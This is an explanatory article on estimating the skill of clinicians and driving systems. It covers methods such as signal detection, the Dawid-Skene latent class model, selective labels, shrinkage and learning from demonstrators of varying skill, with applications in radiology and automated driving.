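# Modelling task expertise in clinical decision making and autonomous driving

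## What a model of task expertise is and what it is used for

A model of task expertise is a rule or program that estimates, case by case, how well a particular person or machine will perform a task, such as reading a scan or braking when another car cuts in. Hospitals, carmakers and regulators need these estimates to decide whose judgement to copy, who should act, and whether a machine may work without a person checking it. These decisions often depend on an estimate that nobody has written down.

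In many breast screening programmes, radiologists still read every mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) twice. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced European clearance for software that clears plainly normal mammograms without a radiologist looking at them (Constantin, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, 2026). According to Vara, every other examination still goes to at least one radiologist. This arrangement is sensible only if the software is right about almost all the scans it marks as normal, and about as reliable on those scans as the radiologists it replaces. These conditions are claims about the expertise of both the software and the radiologists.

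A car with Level 3 automation drives itself under set conditions while the person in the driver's seat stays available to take over. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it prompts that person to drive. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which defines the levels, also allows for the person failing to respond, in which case the car takes a fallback action such as stopping in its lane. The car's designers have to choose how early it should prompt the person and how long it should wait before it stops. The right choice depends on how well someone can drive ten seconds after reading email.

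### Definition

The agent is whoever or whatever performs the task, a radiologist or a driving system alike. A case is one instance of the task, such as one patient's scan or one traffic situation. Task expertise, or skill, is the probability that the agent gets the case right:

$$e(a, x, t) = P(\text{agent } a \text{ is right on case } x \text{ at time } t)$$

"Right" means matching the ground truth, the correct answer for the case, where someone can establish it. A pathologist can usually do so by examining a surgically removed lump under a microscope. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) use this definition in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* to work out when a machine should hand a case to a person.

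Some mistakes are worse than others, though, and in driving there is often no single right action, because several combinations of braking and steering may avoid the same crash. Expected loss handles both problems. It is the sum, over every action the agent might take in the case, of the action's probability times its loss. If every mistake has a loss of 1 and every right answer has a loss of 0, the expected loss is $1 - e$, and the two definitions are equivalent.

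A doctor usually reads a given scan once and is either right or wrong, so a probability for a single case needs careful interpretation. In practice, an expertise model estimates the share of correct answers among cases that look alike in the data, such as patients of the same age with the same tissue density and the same kind of shadow. More detailed data makes these groups smaller and may change the estimate for the same patient.

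Performance on a task depends partly on the agent. *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* (2026), a study of X-rays that doctors use to look for bone infection, found that accuracy differed widely between readers of the same images.

An agent's performance also depends on the case, and its average score can hide how much. Pillong, Walzer and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound*, asked six examiners to judge ultrasound images of 149 lumps in the parotid, the salivary gland in front of the ear. All six gave the same wrong answer on four of the lumps, so even the best examiner's overall score would have been a poor guide to those cases. Driving has a similar problem. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous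 Vehicles*, note that drivers show their typical behaviour in routine traffic but usually perform as well as they can in critical situations. A driver's record in routine traffic therefore reveals little about their emergency braking.

Performance can vary with the time of day. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop study by Alshabibi and colleagues (2020) in which 197 radiologists interpreted mammograms. Their specificity, the share of healthy cases they identified as healthy, was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. An estimate of specificity that left out the time of day would have been off by several percentage points for much of the day.

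### Difficulty, threshold and private information

Expertise models learn from records of past cases, and those records reflect other factors as well as skill. Suppose two doctors each read scans from 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a disease.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased patients called diseased | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy patients called healthy | 810 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
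| Right in total | 890 of 1,000 | 810 of 1,000 |

Doctor A has a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases that a reader calls diseased) of 80% and a specificity (the share of healthy cases called healthy) of 90%. Doctor B has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. If 10% of cases are diseased, a model that only counted correct answers would rate A higher, at 89% to B's 81%. That doesn't settle which doctor is better, because B misses half as many diseased cases.

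Maybe B just calls disease on less suspicion. The decision threshold is how much suspicion an agent needs before acting, and signal detection theory offers a standard way to separate it from skill. The theory assumes that each scan produces some amount of suspicion in the reader, and more of it, on average, when the patient is diseased. Discrimination, written $d'$, is the distance between the average for diseased patients and the average for healthy ones, in standard deviations:

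$$d' = z(\text{sensitivity}) - z(1 - \text{specificity})$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. The difference is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12 for Doctor A and 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12 for Doctor B. The doctors tell sick from healthy equally well, and their accuracy differs only because they use different thresholds for calling a patient sick.

It is also unclear whether A's threshold for calling disease is better than B's. A misses ten more diseased patients than B, and B raises 90 more false alarms than A. If a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, which seems quite possible for a cancer, B's readings have the lower expected loss. The distinction between threshold and discrimination matters in practice because a hospital can ask a doctor to be quicker or slower to call disease, but poor discrimination takes training to fix, if anything can.

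Real readers differ in both respects. Pillong and colleagues found values of $d'$ from 0.83 to 2.52 among their six examiners, and the two who discriminated worst also appeared most willing to call a lump malignant. The examiner with the highest $d'$ had six years' experience of head and neck ultrasound, while two colleagues with about 20 years' experience scored 1.64 and 1.61. This result is a reason not to use years in the job as a model of expertise, although six examiners are too few to show that experience is worthless.

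Attributing every difference to thresholds is also a mistake. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, point out that standard methods for studying why physicians, judges or teachers decide similar cases differently attribute all of the variation to preferences. This excludes the possibility that some of them are better at the job.

The two doctors' patients may also have differed. Suppose that both doctors correctly clear 95% of ordinary healthy scans but only 50% of healthy scans with confusing scar tissue, and that both find every large tumour and 60% of small ones. Suppose also that 100 of A's 900 healthy patients have this scar tissue, compared with 300 of B's, and that A sees 50 large tumours and 50 small ones, while B sees 75 large and 25 small. These numbers produce exactly the table above, even though the two doctors would perform identically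 on any given scan. Even $d'$ does not correct for such differences in the mix of cases.

The cleanest remedy is to show everyone the same cases, as Pillong and colleagues did. Where that is impractical, researchers look for places where patients are assigned to doctors more or less at random. Chan and colleagues show that skill can be partly separated from preference in this setting. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* uses a related framework to split the variation in how often doctors order imaging into differences in how much their patients stand to benefit and differences in the doctors' own tendency to test.

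Private information is harder to deal with because, by definition, it is missing from the data. Suppose Doctor B examined the patients in person, and ten of the tumours that B found were invisible on the scan but easy to feel. On images alone, B would have had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%, which makes $d'$ about 1.68. B would then be a worse reader of scans than A, but the record would not show it. Private information can also make good judgement look bad. If a driver slows for a child behind a parked van, a log of only the surrounding cars will show no reason for braking.

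In the foot X-ray study, the measured gap in skill between radiologists and other readers depended on which images they saw. Radiologists did better on the first image, but the non-radiologists improved significantly more when both groups also saw later images. The study suggests, speculatively, that radiologists had already picked up the subtle early signs.

Whether private information should count as expertise depends on what the model is used for. It should count when choosing who decides about the next patient, because a doctor who can feel the lump is more likely to be right. But if the aim is to train a program that will see only the scan, the doctor's extra successes from feeling the lump are not evidence of skill that the program could copy.

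### What the estimates are for

One use of a model of task expertise is to decide how much weight to give an agent's statements or actions when learning from them. In robotics and automated driving, the learning data are usually demonstrations, which are records of the situations an agent met and the actions it took. A program can learn a policy from these records, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Engineers call this imitation learning. Its standard form treats every demonstrator as equally good, so the program learns their bad habits along with their good ones.

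In *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022), Beliaev, Shih and colleagues estimated each demonstrator's skill in each situation while learning the policy. One of their examples is a household robot that learns from two people, one good at washing dishes and the other at vacuuming, and should copy each person at the task they do well. Their method outperformed competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. The settings were grid worlds, robot control and chess endgames, so the result supports the principle more than any particular use in a clinic or on a road.

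Other programs try to recover the demonstrator's reward function, a numerical statement of what an agent is trying to achieve. A driver's reward function might add points for progress and subtract many for a collision. If these programs assume the wrong level of skill, they can infer the wrong goals. For example, a driver who brakes late may enjoy speed or have slow reactions, but a program that assumes perfect skill will infer that the driver wanted to brake late.

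A ranking of demonstrators is very useful for deciding how much weight to give each one, and relative weights are even more useful. The simplest scheme multiplies each agent's records by a weight, and halving all the weights does not change the learned policy. Weighing demonstrators therefore doesn't require knowing whether the best one is right 95% or 85% of the time.

Choosing who acts is more demanding because it requires comparing two agents on the case at hand. One rule is to hand the case over when the human is at least as likely as the machine to be right. A radiologist who is better than a program on average may be worse on a particular scan, so the comparison needs a probability for each case. The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that among all the cases where a model gives an agent a 90% chance of being right, the agent is right about 90% of the time. Suppose a program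 has a 90% chance of being right about a scan and the radiologist has an 80% chance, but the expertise model puts the radiologist's chance at 95%. The scan goes to the radiologist, and the chance of a right answer is ten percentage points lower than if the program had read it. This can happen even if the model ranks all the radiologists in the hospital perfectly.

A car's level of automation determines which agents there are to choose between. In *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language summary from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the person drives and monitors the road at Levels 0 to 2, even when the car steers and controls its speed. At Level 3 the system drives, and the person must be available to take over on request. At Level 4 the system drives without a human driver in limited areas, and at Level 5 it does so on all roads and in all conditions. Automated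 driving systems are those at Levels 3 to 5, which perform the whole driving task, at least under set conditions.

SAE International defines the levels by the role that the design expects of each party, regardless of what that party actually does. They are not grades of skill, although people often read them that way. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. A Level 4 system could therefore be a worse driver than a Level 3 system. Human skill still matters at Levels 4 and 5, because operators use remote assistants to support these vehicles. Guidance from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry body, covers how operators should train and qualify these assistants and measure their performance (AVSC, 2026).

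The last use is judging whether a machine may be deployed at all. A ranking is not enough for this, because the best system may still be dangerous. A regulator needs a pass mark and an estimate of the machine's skill, across a stated range of cases, that is precise enough to show whether it passes. In driving, the pass mark is often based on human performance. According to Wang and colleagues, United Nations Regulation 157 requires certain Level 3 systems to perform at least as well as a careful and competent human driver. The decision then depends on estimates of both the machine's skill and the human driver's, and an error in the human estimate shifts the pass mark.

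A model may not keep performing as well as it did when it was approved. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, concedes that even the best model's performance can shift outside the controlled conditions of a study. The company's monitoring system tracks changes in mammography hardware and daily performance signals at each screening site. When those signals leave set limits, the system sends every scan at the site back to the radiologists.

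## Estimating a clinician's skill from diagnoses

For many patients, nobody ever establishes the correct diagnosis, and the hospital has only clinicians' opinions on file. It is still possible to estimate the clinicians' skill, even though the only answers to mark them against are their own. This works well as long as they make their mistakes independently. When outcomes are discovered later, they are usually known for only some patients, which calls for a different method.

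### When nobody knows the right answer

The simplest approach is to take a majority vote and mark each reader against it. This treats all readers as equally good, so two poor readers can outvote an excellent one, who then scores badly.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates clinicians' error rates and the correct ratings together. Its data came from anaesthetists who rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. The anaesthetists all worked from the same standard form for each patient, and the correct ratings were not known. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) reanalyses these data.

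The method has four steps when the only possible answers are diseased and healthy. Let $y_{ij}$ be 1 if reader $j$ calls patient $i$ diseased and 0 otherwise.

1. Guess the answers. Give each patient a probability of disease, $\mu_i$. A common starting value is the share of readers who called that patient diseased.

2. Compute each reader's sensitivity $\alpha_j$ and specificity $\beta_j$ as if those probabilities were correct, along with the prevalence $p$, the share of all $N$ patients who have the disease:

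$$\alpha_j = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i\, y_{ij}}{\sum_i \mu_i}, \qquad \beta_j = \frac{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)(1-y_{ij})}{\sum_i (1-\mu_i)}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mu_i$$

3. Re-weight the answers using those error rates:

$$\mu_i = \frac{p\,a_i}{p\,a_i + (1-p)\,b_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is the probability of the calls that patient $i$ received if the patient is diseased, and $b_i$ is their probability if the patient is healthy. Each is a product with one factor per reader:

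$$a_i = \prod_j \alpha_j^{y_{ij}}(1-\alpha_j)^{1-y_{ij}}, \qquad b_i = \prod_j \beta_j^{1-y_{ij}}(1-\beta_j)^{y_{ij}}$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose reader A calls a patient diseased, while readers B and C call the same patient healthy. The patient starts with $\mu_i = 1/3$, so in the first round A's call counts as one third of a disease found and two thirds of a false alarm. Over many patients, suppose the rounds settle on a prevalence of 20%, a sensitivity and specificity of 95% for A, and 60% on both measures for B and C. Step 3 then gives

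$$\mu_i = \frac{0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.2 \times 0.95 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.05 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.0304}{0.0448} \approx 0.68$$

Most readers say the patient is healthy, but weighting their votes by skill gives a 68% chance of disease. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the weight of a reader's vote is the log-odds of their sensitivity plus the log-odds of their specificity. A's vote therefore counts about seven times as much as B's.

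It may still seem mysterious that the rounds could find out that A is the good reader. The information comes from who agrees with whom. Take the simple case in which each reader's sensitivity equals their specificity, and call this number $r$. For each pair of readers, double the share of cases on which they agree and subtract 1, which gives a score $c$. If their errors are independent, $c_{AB} = (2r_A - 1)(2r_B - 1)$, and the three pairs together give

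$$(2r_A - 1)^2 = \frac{c_{AB}\, c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}$$

In the example, A agrees with B on 59% of cases and with C on 59%, while B and C agree on only 52%. The scores are 0.18, 0.18 and 0.04, and the formula gives an accuracy of 95% for A. Good readers agree more often with all the others because the correct diagnosis is the only thing that influences every reader's answers.

The method normally needs three readers because two supply too little data to estimate all the unknowns. With two possible answers, two readers have five unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and the prevalence), but their calls supply only three independent frequencies. Three readers have seven unknowns, and their eight possible patterns of calls supply exactly seven independent frequencies. According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), the calls alone are enough if there are at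 least three informative readers whose errors are independent given the true answer. The analyst must also assume which label means "diseased" and which means "healthy", because swapping them throughout and treating good readers as bad ones would fit the data equally well.

*A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) uses a simpler version of the method to rate language models from their agreement. It estimates one reliability figure per model, whereas Dawid and Skene used a full table of error rates, with a row for each true category and a column for each answer. On the anaesthetists' four-point scale, the full table requires estimating 12 independent numbers for each anaesthetist from only 45 patients.

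### Hard cases and different kinds of skill

The basic method assumes that a reader's error rates are the same for every patient. Raykar and colleagues kept this assumption, which they call reasonable but not entirely true, since some radiologists are better at finding certain kinds of lesion. They added a program that learns to diagnose from the images' features while the method estimates the readers' skill. The program's prediction for each patient replaces the overall prevalence in step 3.

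The first test of the method used 2,115 suspicious regions from mammograms with known biopsy results and five simulated radiologists, two good and three poor. Accuracy was measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The estimated answers had an AUC of 0.991, against 0.962 for majority voting. But the simulated radiologists made errors in exactly the way the model assumes, so this result mostly confirms that the algebra is correct. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions on breast MRI, the gap was much smaller, at 0.944 against 0.937. The diagnostic program gained more from the method, with an AUC of 0.879, compared with 0.828 when trained on majority votes and 0.909 when trained on the biopsy results.

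A later step was to let difficulty vary from case to case. In a model known as GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presents alongside Dawid and Skene's, the probability that reader $m$ is right about case $i$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_m \beta_i}}$$

In this formula, $\alpha_m$ is the reader's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the case is. A reader with an ability of 2 is right 98% of the time on a case with an easiness of 2, and 62% of the time on a case with an easiness of 0.25. At an easiness of zero, even the best reader is right only 50% of the time.

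GLAD has no decision threshold, so it can't represent two equally able readers, one of whom calls disease on less suspicion. In 2010 Welinder, Branson and colleagues, in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, put difficulty, threshold and several kinds of skill into one model. Each image has a position $x_i$ on one or more scales, such as how duck-like a bird looks in its beak and in its plumage. Each reader sees that position blurred by personal noise $\sigma_j$, pays more attention to some scales than others (the weights $w_j$), and says yes if the total passes a personal threshold $\tau_j$:

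$$P(\text{reader } j \text{ says yes to image } i) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w_j \cdot x_i - \tau_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

$\Phi$ converts a position on the standard bell curve into a probability. A competent reader has a small $\sigma_j$, and hard images lie close to the correct dividing line. With a single scale, this is the signal detection model behind $d'$, except that it does not require the true answers.

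Welinder and colleagues asked 40 online workers per image to tell two species of bird apart in 200 photographs, and their model recovered the right species more often than majority voting, Dawid and Skene's method or GLAD. In simulations its advantage was small but consistent. GLAD did worse than a plain majority vote when readers' thresholds differed a lot, so it may also do poorly in medicine, where thresholds do differ. Estimating two scales instead of one gives more detail but took more data, and a hospital can seldom get 40 opinions on a scan.

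### Readers who make the same mistakes

All of these methods treat agreement as a sign of skill, which is a mistake when readers agree because they share an error. Suppose that B and C, who are each right 60% of the time, learned the same bad habits from the same teacher and now agree on 80% of cases instead of 52%. Nothing else changes, and A is still right 95% of the time. The agreement score is now 0.18 for A with either B or C, and 0.60 for B with C. The same formula estimates A's accuracy at 62% and that of B and C at 89%. A hospital that relied on these estimates would overrule its best reader whenever the other two disagreed with her.

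The wrong estimates also reproduce all three agreement rates perfectly, so an analyst couldn't detect the error from those rates. This is a general problem. According to a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, Albert and Dodd showed in 2004 that the estimated error rates depend on what the analyst assumes about shared errors, and that the data can hardly ever show which assumption is right. In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, Van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues found that analysts can't safely rely on standard tests of a model's fit to catch the problem.

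*Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (2024) gives two reasons why laboratory tests may share errors. The tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or they may all work better on severe disease. The second reason also applies to people. Raykar and colleagues note that almost every radiologist spots an advanced cancer, so their calls are correlated even if they never confer. Without pathology results, any of these methods would have scored Pillong and colleagues' six examiners as correct on the four lumps that they all got wrong.

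It is uncertain how common shared errors are among radiologists. *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images* found that radiologists' perceptual biases are substantially individual, and that these individual biases can far outweigh the shared ones. This helps Dawid and Skene's method, because individual biases tend to cancel out. It doesn't rule out particular cases that all radiologists get wrong in the same way.

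Analysts can build shared errors into the model. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (2026) explains that one family of models adds a term for each group of tests that might err together, while another gives each patient a hidden trait, such as severity, that affects every result. In the simulations of *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023), allowing for shared errors among diseased patients reduced precision very little even when there were none, which is a decent reason to do it by default. Wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates there, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth. So a hospital that marks its trainees against a senior consultant would probably do better with Dawid and Skene's method, even if the clinicians share some errors.

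The problem is extreme when a machine judges the same thing repeatedly. *BayesPath* (2026) describes an AI system for pathology that examines a slide in several views and votes on the diagnosis each time. Because the votes come from one program and one slide, ten votes carry less information than ten independent opinions. The method raises each vote's probability to the power of one over the number of votes, so that all the votes on a slide count as a single observation. With that change, an adapted version of Dawid and Skene's method estimates the program's error rates without any labelled slides.

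The best way to deal with shared errors is to establish the true diagnosis for some of the patients. Albert and Dodd later found that doing this for even a small percentage of cases makes the estimates insensitive to assumptions about those errors. But doctors don't choose patients for biopsy at random, so the patients whose diagnoses are confirmed may not be representative.

### When outcomes are known for only some patients

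A doctor's decision to order a biopsy determines which patients' outcomes are recorded, which economists call the selective-labels problem. Suppose one doctor sends 50 of 1,000 patients for a biopsy and 25 have cancer, while another sends 200 of 1,000 and 40 have cancer. If the two groups of patients are alike, the first doctor has missed at least 15 cancers. None of those missed cancers appears in the biopsy records, so the first doctor's referrals look more accurate, at 50% compared with 20%.

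In pneumonia, a radiologist's false alarms are harder to detect than misses. Patients diagnosed with pneumonia get antibiotics and usually recover whether or not they had it, so their recovery doesn't show whether the diagnosis was correct. When the radiologist misses pneumonia, some of the patients get worse and come back.

This is enough to compare radiologists if chance decides who reads which X-ray. Let $P$ be the share of patients whom a radiologist diagnoses, $M$ the share of all patients whom the radiologist misses, and $S$ the share who really have pneumonia. Then

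$$\text{true positive rate} = 1 - \frac{M}{S}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{P + M - S}{1 - S}$$

The true positive rate is sensitivity, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Nobody knows $S$, but if cases are assigned at random, it is about the same for every radiologist. Here are three hypothetical radiologists, assuming $S$ is 10%.

| | Diagnoses | Misses | True positive rate | False positive rate | $d'$ |
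|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist X | 12% | 2% | 80% | 4.4% | 2.54 |
| Radiologist Y | 15% | 3% | 70% | 8.9% | 1.87 |
| Radiologist Z | 18% | 1% | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots true positives against false positives, separates skill from threshold. A radiologist who becomes more willing to diagnose pneumonia moves up and to the right along a curve, catching more cases and raising more false alarms. A more skilled radiologist is on a higher curve. X and Z are on almost the same curve, so they differ mainly in threshold. Y catches less pneumonia than X and raises more false alarms, which a change of threshold alone cannot explain. This comparison holds for any value of $S$, because Y has both more misses and a larger sum of diagnoses and misses.

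If a group of radiologists differed only in threshold, each extra diagnosis would either catch a patient whom a stricter colleague missed or add a false alarm. Radiologists who diagnosed more would then never miss more, which gives a simple way to check whether threshold is the only difference between them.

Chan and colleagues made this comparison using chest X-rays from emergency departments in the US Veterans Health Administration. Within a hospital, at a given time of day and week, shift schedules largely determined which radiologist read an X-ray. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient left without a pneumonia diagnosis but received one within ten days. The radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed more of it, which differences in threshold alone can't explain. In the estimated model, variation in skill accounts for 39% of the variation in radiologists' decisions.

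Skill and threshold were also linked. According to the Microeconomic Insights summary, *The role of diagnostic skill*, radiologists regard a miss as worse than needless treatment, so the less skilled ones diagnose more patients. Diagnosing more is sensible for a radiologist who knows they can't tell the cases apart very well.

Differences in skill also make uniform guidelines less attractive. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia and that a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Under the bell-curve model, a radiologist with a $d'$ of 2.5 does best by diagnosing pneumonia in about 185 patients. One with a $d'$ of 1.5 does best by diagnosing it in about 281, with 23 misses and 204 false alarms. If a guideline makes the weaker radiologist match the stronger one's 185 diagnoses, false alarms fall by about 84 but misses rise by 12. The weaker radiologist then does more harm than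 before, because 12 misses are as bad as 108 false alarms.

Chan and colleagues conclude that policies to improve skill would do better than uniform guidelines. This matters for campaigns against overuse such as Choosing Wisely. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* recounts that in 2012 the campaign urged American doctors to cut back on 45 common tests and procedures, more than half of them imaging. Some doctors probably test too much out of habit. Others may test a lot because they are less sure who is ill, and telling them to test less doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

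The most important of the estimate's assumptions is that patients are randomly assigned to doctors, but doctors who can choose their patients do so. *Association of Clinical Characteristics With Variation in Emergency Physician Preferences for Patients* found that some emergency physicians preferred older and sicker patients while others preferred the opposite. The differences disappeared on overnight shifts, when a single physician was on duty and had to see everyone. After adjusting for these preferences, 75% of the physicians in the most expensive fifth moved to a less expensive one. The study measured the cost of care, not radiologists' accuracy, but it shows that wrongly assuming random assignment can badly distort a ranking.

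The count of misses is also imperfect, because some patients catch pneumonia after the visit and others go to a different hospital. Treating doctors also override the radiologist. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, one clinician described treating many patients "to cover in case it is pneumonia", and another said that a clear X-ray doesn't rule the disease out. If a patient whose pneumonia the radiologist missed gets antibiotics anyway and recovers, the miss is never recorded. This matters little when comparing radiologists if it happens equally often to all of them, but it matters more if emergency doctors know which radiologists to second-guess.

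Also, each radiologist has only one point on the plot, so deciding which curve X and Z are on requires an assumption about the curve's shape. This makes the 39% figure less certain than the finding that skill varies.

*Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* reports results from another setting that are partly consistent with this pattern. Junior doctors suspected pneumonia in the right lung more often than board-certified radiologists reading the same chest X-rays, as Chan and colleagues' account would predict, but the groups hardly differed for the left lung. The juniors from outside radiology reported fluid around the lungs least often. Less skilled readers therefore don't report every disease more often. The theory predicts more frequent diagnosis only where less skilled readers fear a miss much more than a false alarm.

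### Few cases per clinician

Sensitivity can be estimated only from patients who have the disease, and an individual clinician may see few of them, although the discussion so far has assumed plenty of cases. If one patient in 200 has the disease, a radiologist has to read about 4,000 scans to see 20 cases.

If ten radiologists each have a true sensitivity of exactly 80% and each see 20 diseased patients, the highest scorer will typically detect the disease in 18 or 19 of them and the lowest scorer in 13 or 14, by chance alone. Their measured sensitivities would range from about 65% to 95%, even though they are equally skilled.

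The usual remedy is shrinkage, which pulls each person's result towards the group average, and pulls harder the fewer cases there are:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{n \times \text{own rate} + m \times \text{group average}}{n + m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of relevant cases the clinician has seen, and $m$ is the weight given to the group average, measured in cases. Suppose the average is 80% and $m$ is 20. A newcomer who has found 5 cancers out of 5 gets an estimate of 84%, and a colleague who has found 95 out of 100 gets 92.5%. Their raw rates, 100% and 95%, would have ranked the newcomer higher.

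The right value of $m$ depends on how much clinicians' true sensitivities vary. If they have a standard deviation of just under 9 percentage points around a mean of 80%, $m$ is about 20. If the standard deviation is 4 points, $m$ is about 99, because a result far from the average is then more likely to be due to luck.

Shrinkage also fixes a fault in Dawid and Skene's method. Pullin and colleagues point out that the standard procedure often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1. If a reader with an estimated sensitivity of 100% calls a patient healthy, step 3 sets that patient's probability of disease to zero, whatever the other readers say. Raykar and colleagues avoid this by giving each reader's sensitivity and specificity a prior distribution, which works like adding imaginary earlier cases. Pullin and colleagues' software starts each reader with roughly eight such cases for each true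 category, 60% of them answered correctly.

A hierarchical version of the method estimates the group average and the spread from the data, so the analyst doesn't have to pick $m$. Pullin and colleagues report that in earlier simulations and examples, this version generally predicted the true categories better than the original.

Shrinkage distorts the estimate most for clinicians whose skill is far from the group average. A new doctor who has found 1 cancer out of 4 gets an unremarkable estimate of 71%. If the doctor is in fact dangerous, the estimate will stay too high until they have seen many more patients. A hospital that is looking for dangerous readers should therefore check the range of plausible values as well as the estimate, or have the newcomer read a set of old scans with known answers. The choice of group matters too, because pulling a trainee's result towards an average made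 up mostly of specialists overstates the trainee's skill. This error is largest in the first months, when the trainee has the fewest cases.

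## Estimating skill from recorded actions

A radiologist reading a scan makes a single decision, which usually has one right answer. Treating a patient in intensive care takes dozens of decisions, each of which changes the situation the doctor faces next. If a doctor gives too much fluid at midnight, the patient may be short of breath by four in the morning, and even an excellent decision then may come too late. If the patient died, the death alone would not be enough to tell which of the night's decisions was the bad one. Driving has the same problem, with the decisions seconds apart.

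Demonstrators also face different situations. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, give the example of cars that take the best routes to the same goal from different distances. Scoring them by travel time would rate the nearby cars higher, even though all the drives are equally worth copying. Cao and Sadigh therefore adjust each score for the starting point. Scoring doctors by patient outcomes could similarly underrate the best ones if they treat the sickest patients. Cao and Sadigh's method also checks whether the learner can physically do what the demonstrator did, since a lorry, for instance, cannot brake as late as a sports car.

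There is often no agreed right answer to judge an action against. When a patient in intensive care has dangerously low blood pressure (hypotension), doctors can give fluids, drugs that tighten the blood vessels (vasopressors), both, or neither. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) notes that several guidelines exist but there is no widespread consensus on how to apply them. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding situations in which clinicians choose very different treatments. Some of this variation may come from differences in skill, but some may reflect choices between equally good options.

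### Skill as distance from random choice

Beliaev and colleagues' imitation learning method, known as ILEED, estimates the best policy and the demonstrators' skill together, much as Dawid and Skene's method estimates diagnoses and error rates together. It represents each situation $s$ by a short list of numbers, $f(s)$, one for each of several hidden skills, which measure how much that skill matters there. It represents each demonstrator $i$ by a list of the same length, $\omega_i$, which measures how good the demonstrator is at each of those skills. The demonstrator's skill in the situation is

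$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(f(s) \cdot \omega_i\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The model multiplies the person's list and the situation's list entry by entry, adds up the results, and uses the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to convert the total to a skill between 0 and 1. For example, a driver who is good on motorways and poor at city junctions might have the list (1, −1). In a motorway situation with the list (2, 0.6), the total is 1.4 and the driver's skill is about 0.8. At a city junction with the list (0.6, 2), the total is −1.4 and the skill is about 0.2.

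ILEED then assumes that the demonstrator's policy is a mixture of the best policy, $\pi^*$, and random choice among the $|A|$ available actions:

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a \mid s) + \frac{1 - \rho_i(s)}{|A|}$$

Suppose there are four possible actions and the best policy brakes 90% of the time, both on the motorway and at the junction. The model then predicts that this driver brakes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 77% of the time on the motorway and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 38% of the time at the junction. For continuous actions, such as steering, ILEED widens the spread of likely actions around the best ones as skill falls.

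The program is given only the situations, the actions and the identity of each demonstrator. From these it estimates the best policy and both sets of lists, adjusting its estimates until the recorded actions are as probable as possible. Demonstrators who act consistently with the estimated best policy get a high skill estimate, which gives their records more influence on that policy. If the program set everyone's skill to 1, the method would be ordinary imitation learning.

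However, more than one combination of best policy and skill can explain the same actions. In the braking example, if the best policy splits its remaining 10% evenly among the other three actions, a best policy that always brakes would give exactly the same predictions with a driver skill of 0.69 on the motorway and 0.17 at the junction. The program could therefore give the best action too high a probability and compensate by rating every driver as less skilled.

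Beliaev and colleagues prove that there is only one solution for the best policy when the situations overlap enough in the skills they need. If a wet junction needs a known combination of the skills for wet roads and for junctions, a driver's skill there follows from their skill on wet roads and at junctions. The program then can't make a false policy fit by lowering its estimate of everyone's skill at wet junctions, because that would worsen its predictions elsewhere. Having more demonstrators helps because a false explanation has to fit all of them. But the proof assumes that the program is given the correct list of skills for every situation, that every demonstrator visits every situation, and that people make mistakes at random. In practice, the program has to learn the lists from the same data.

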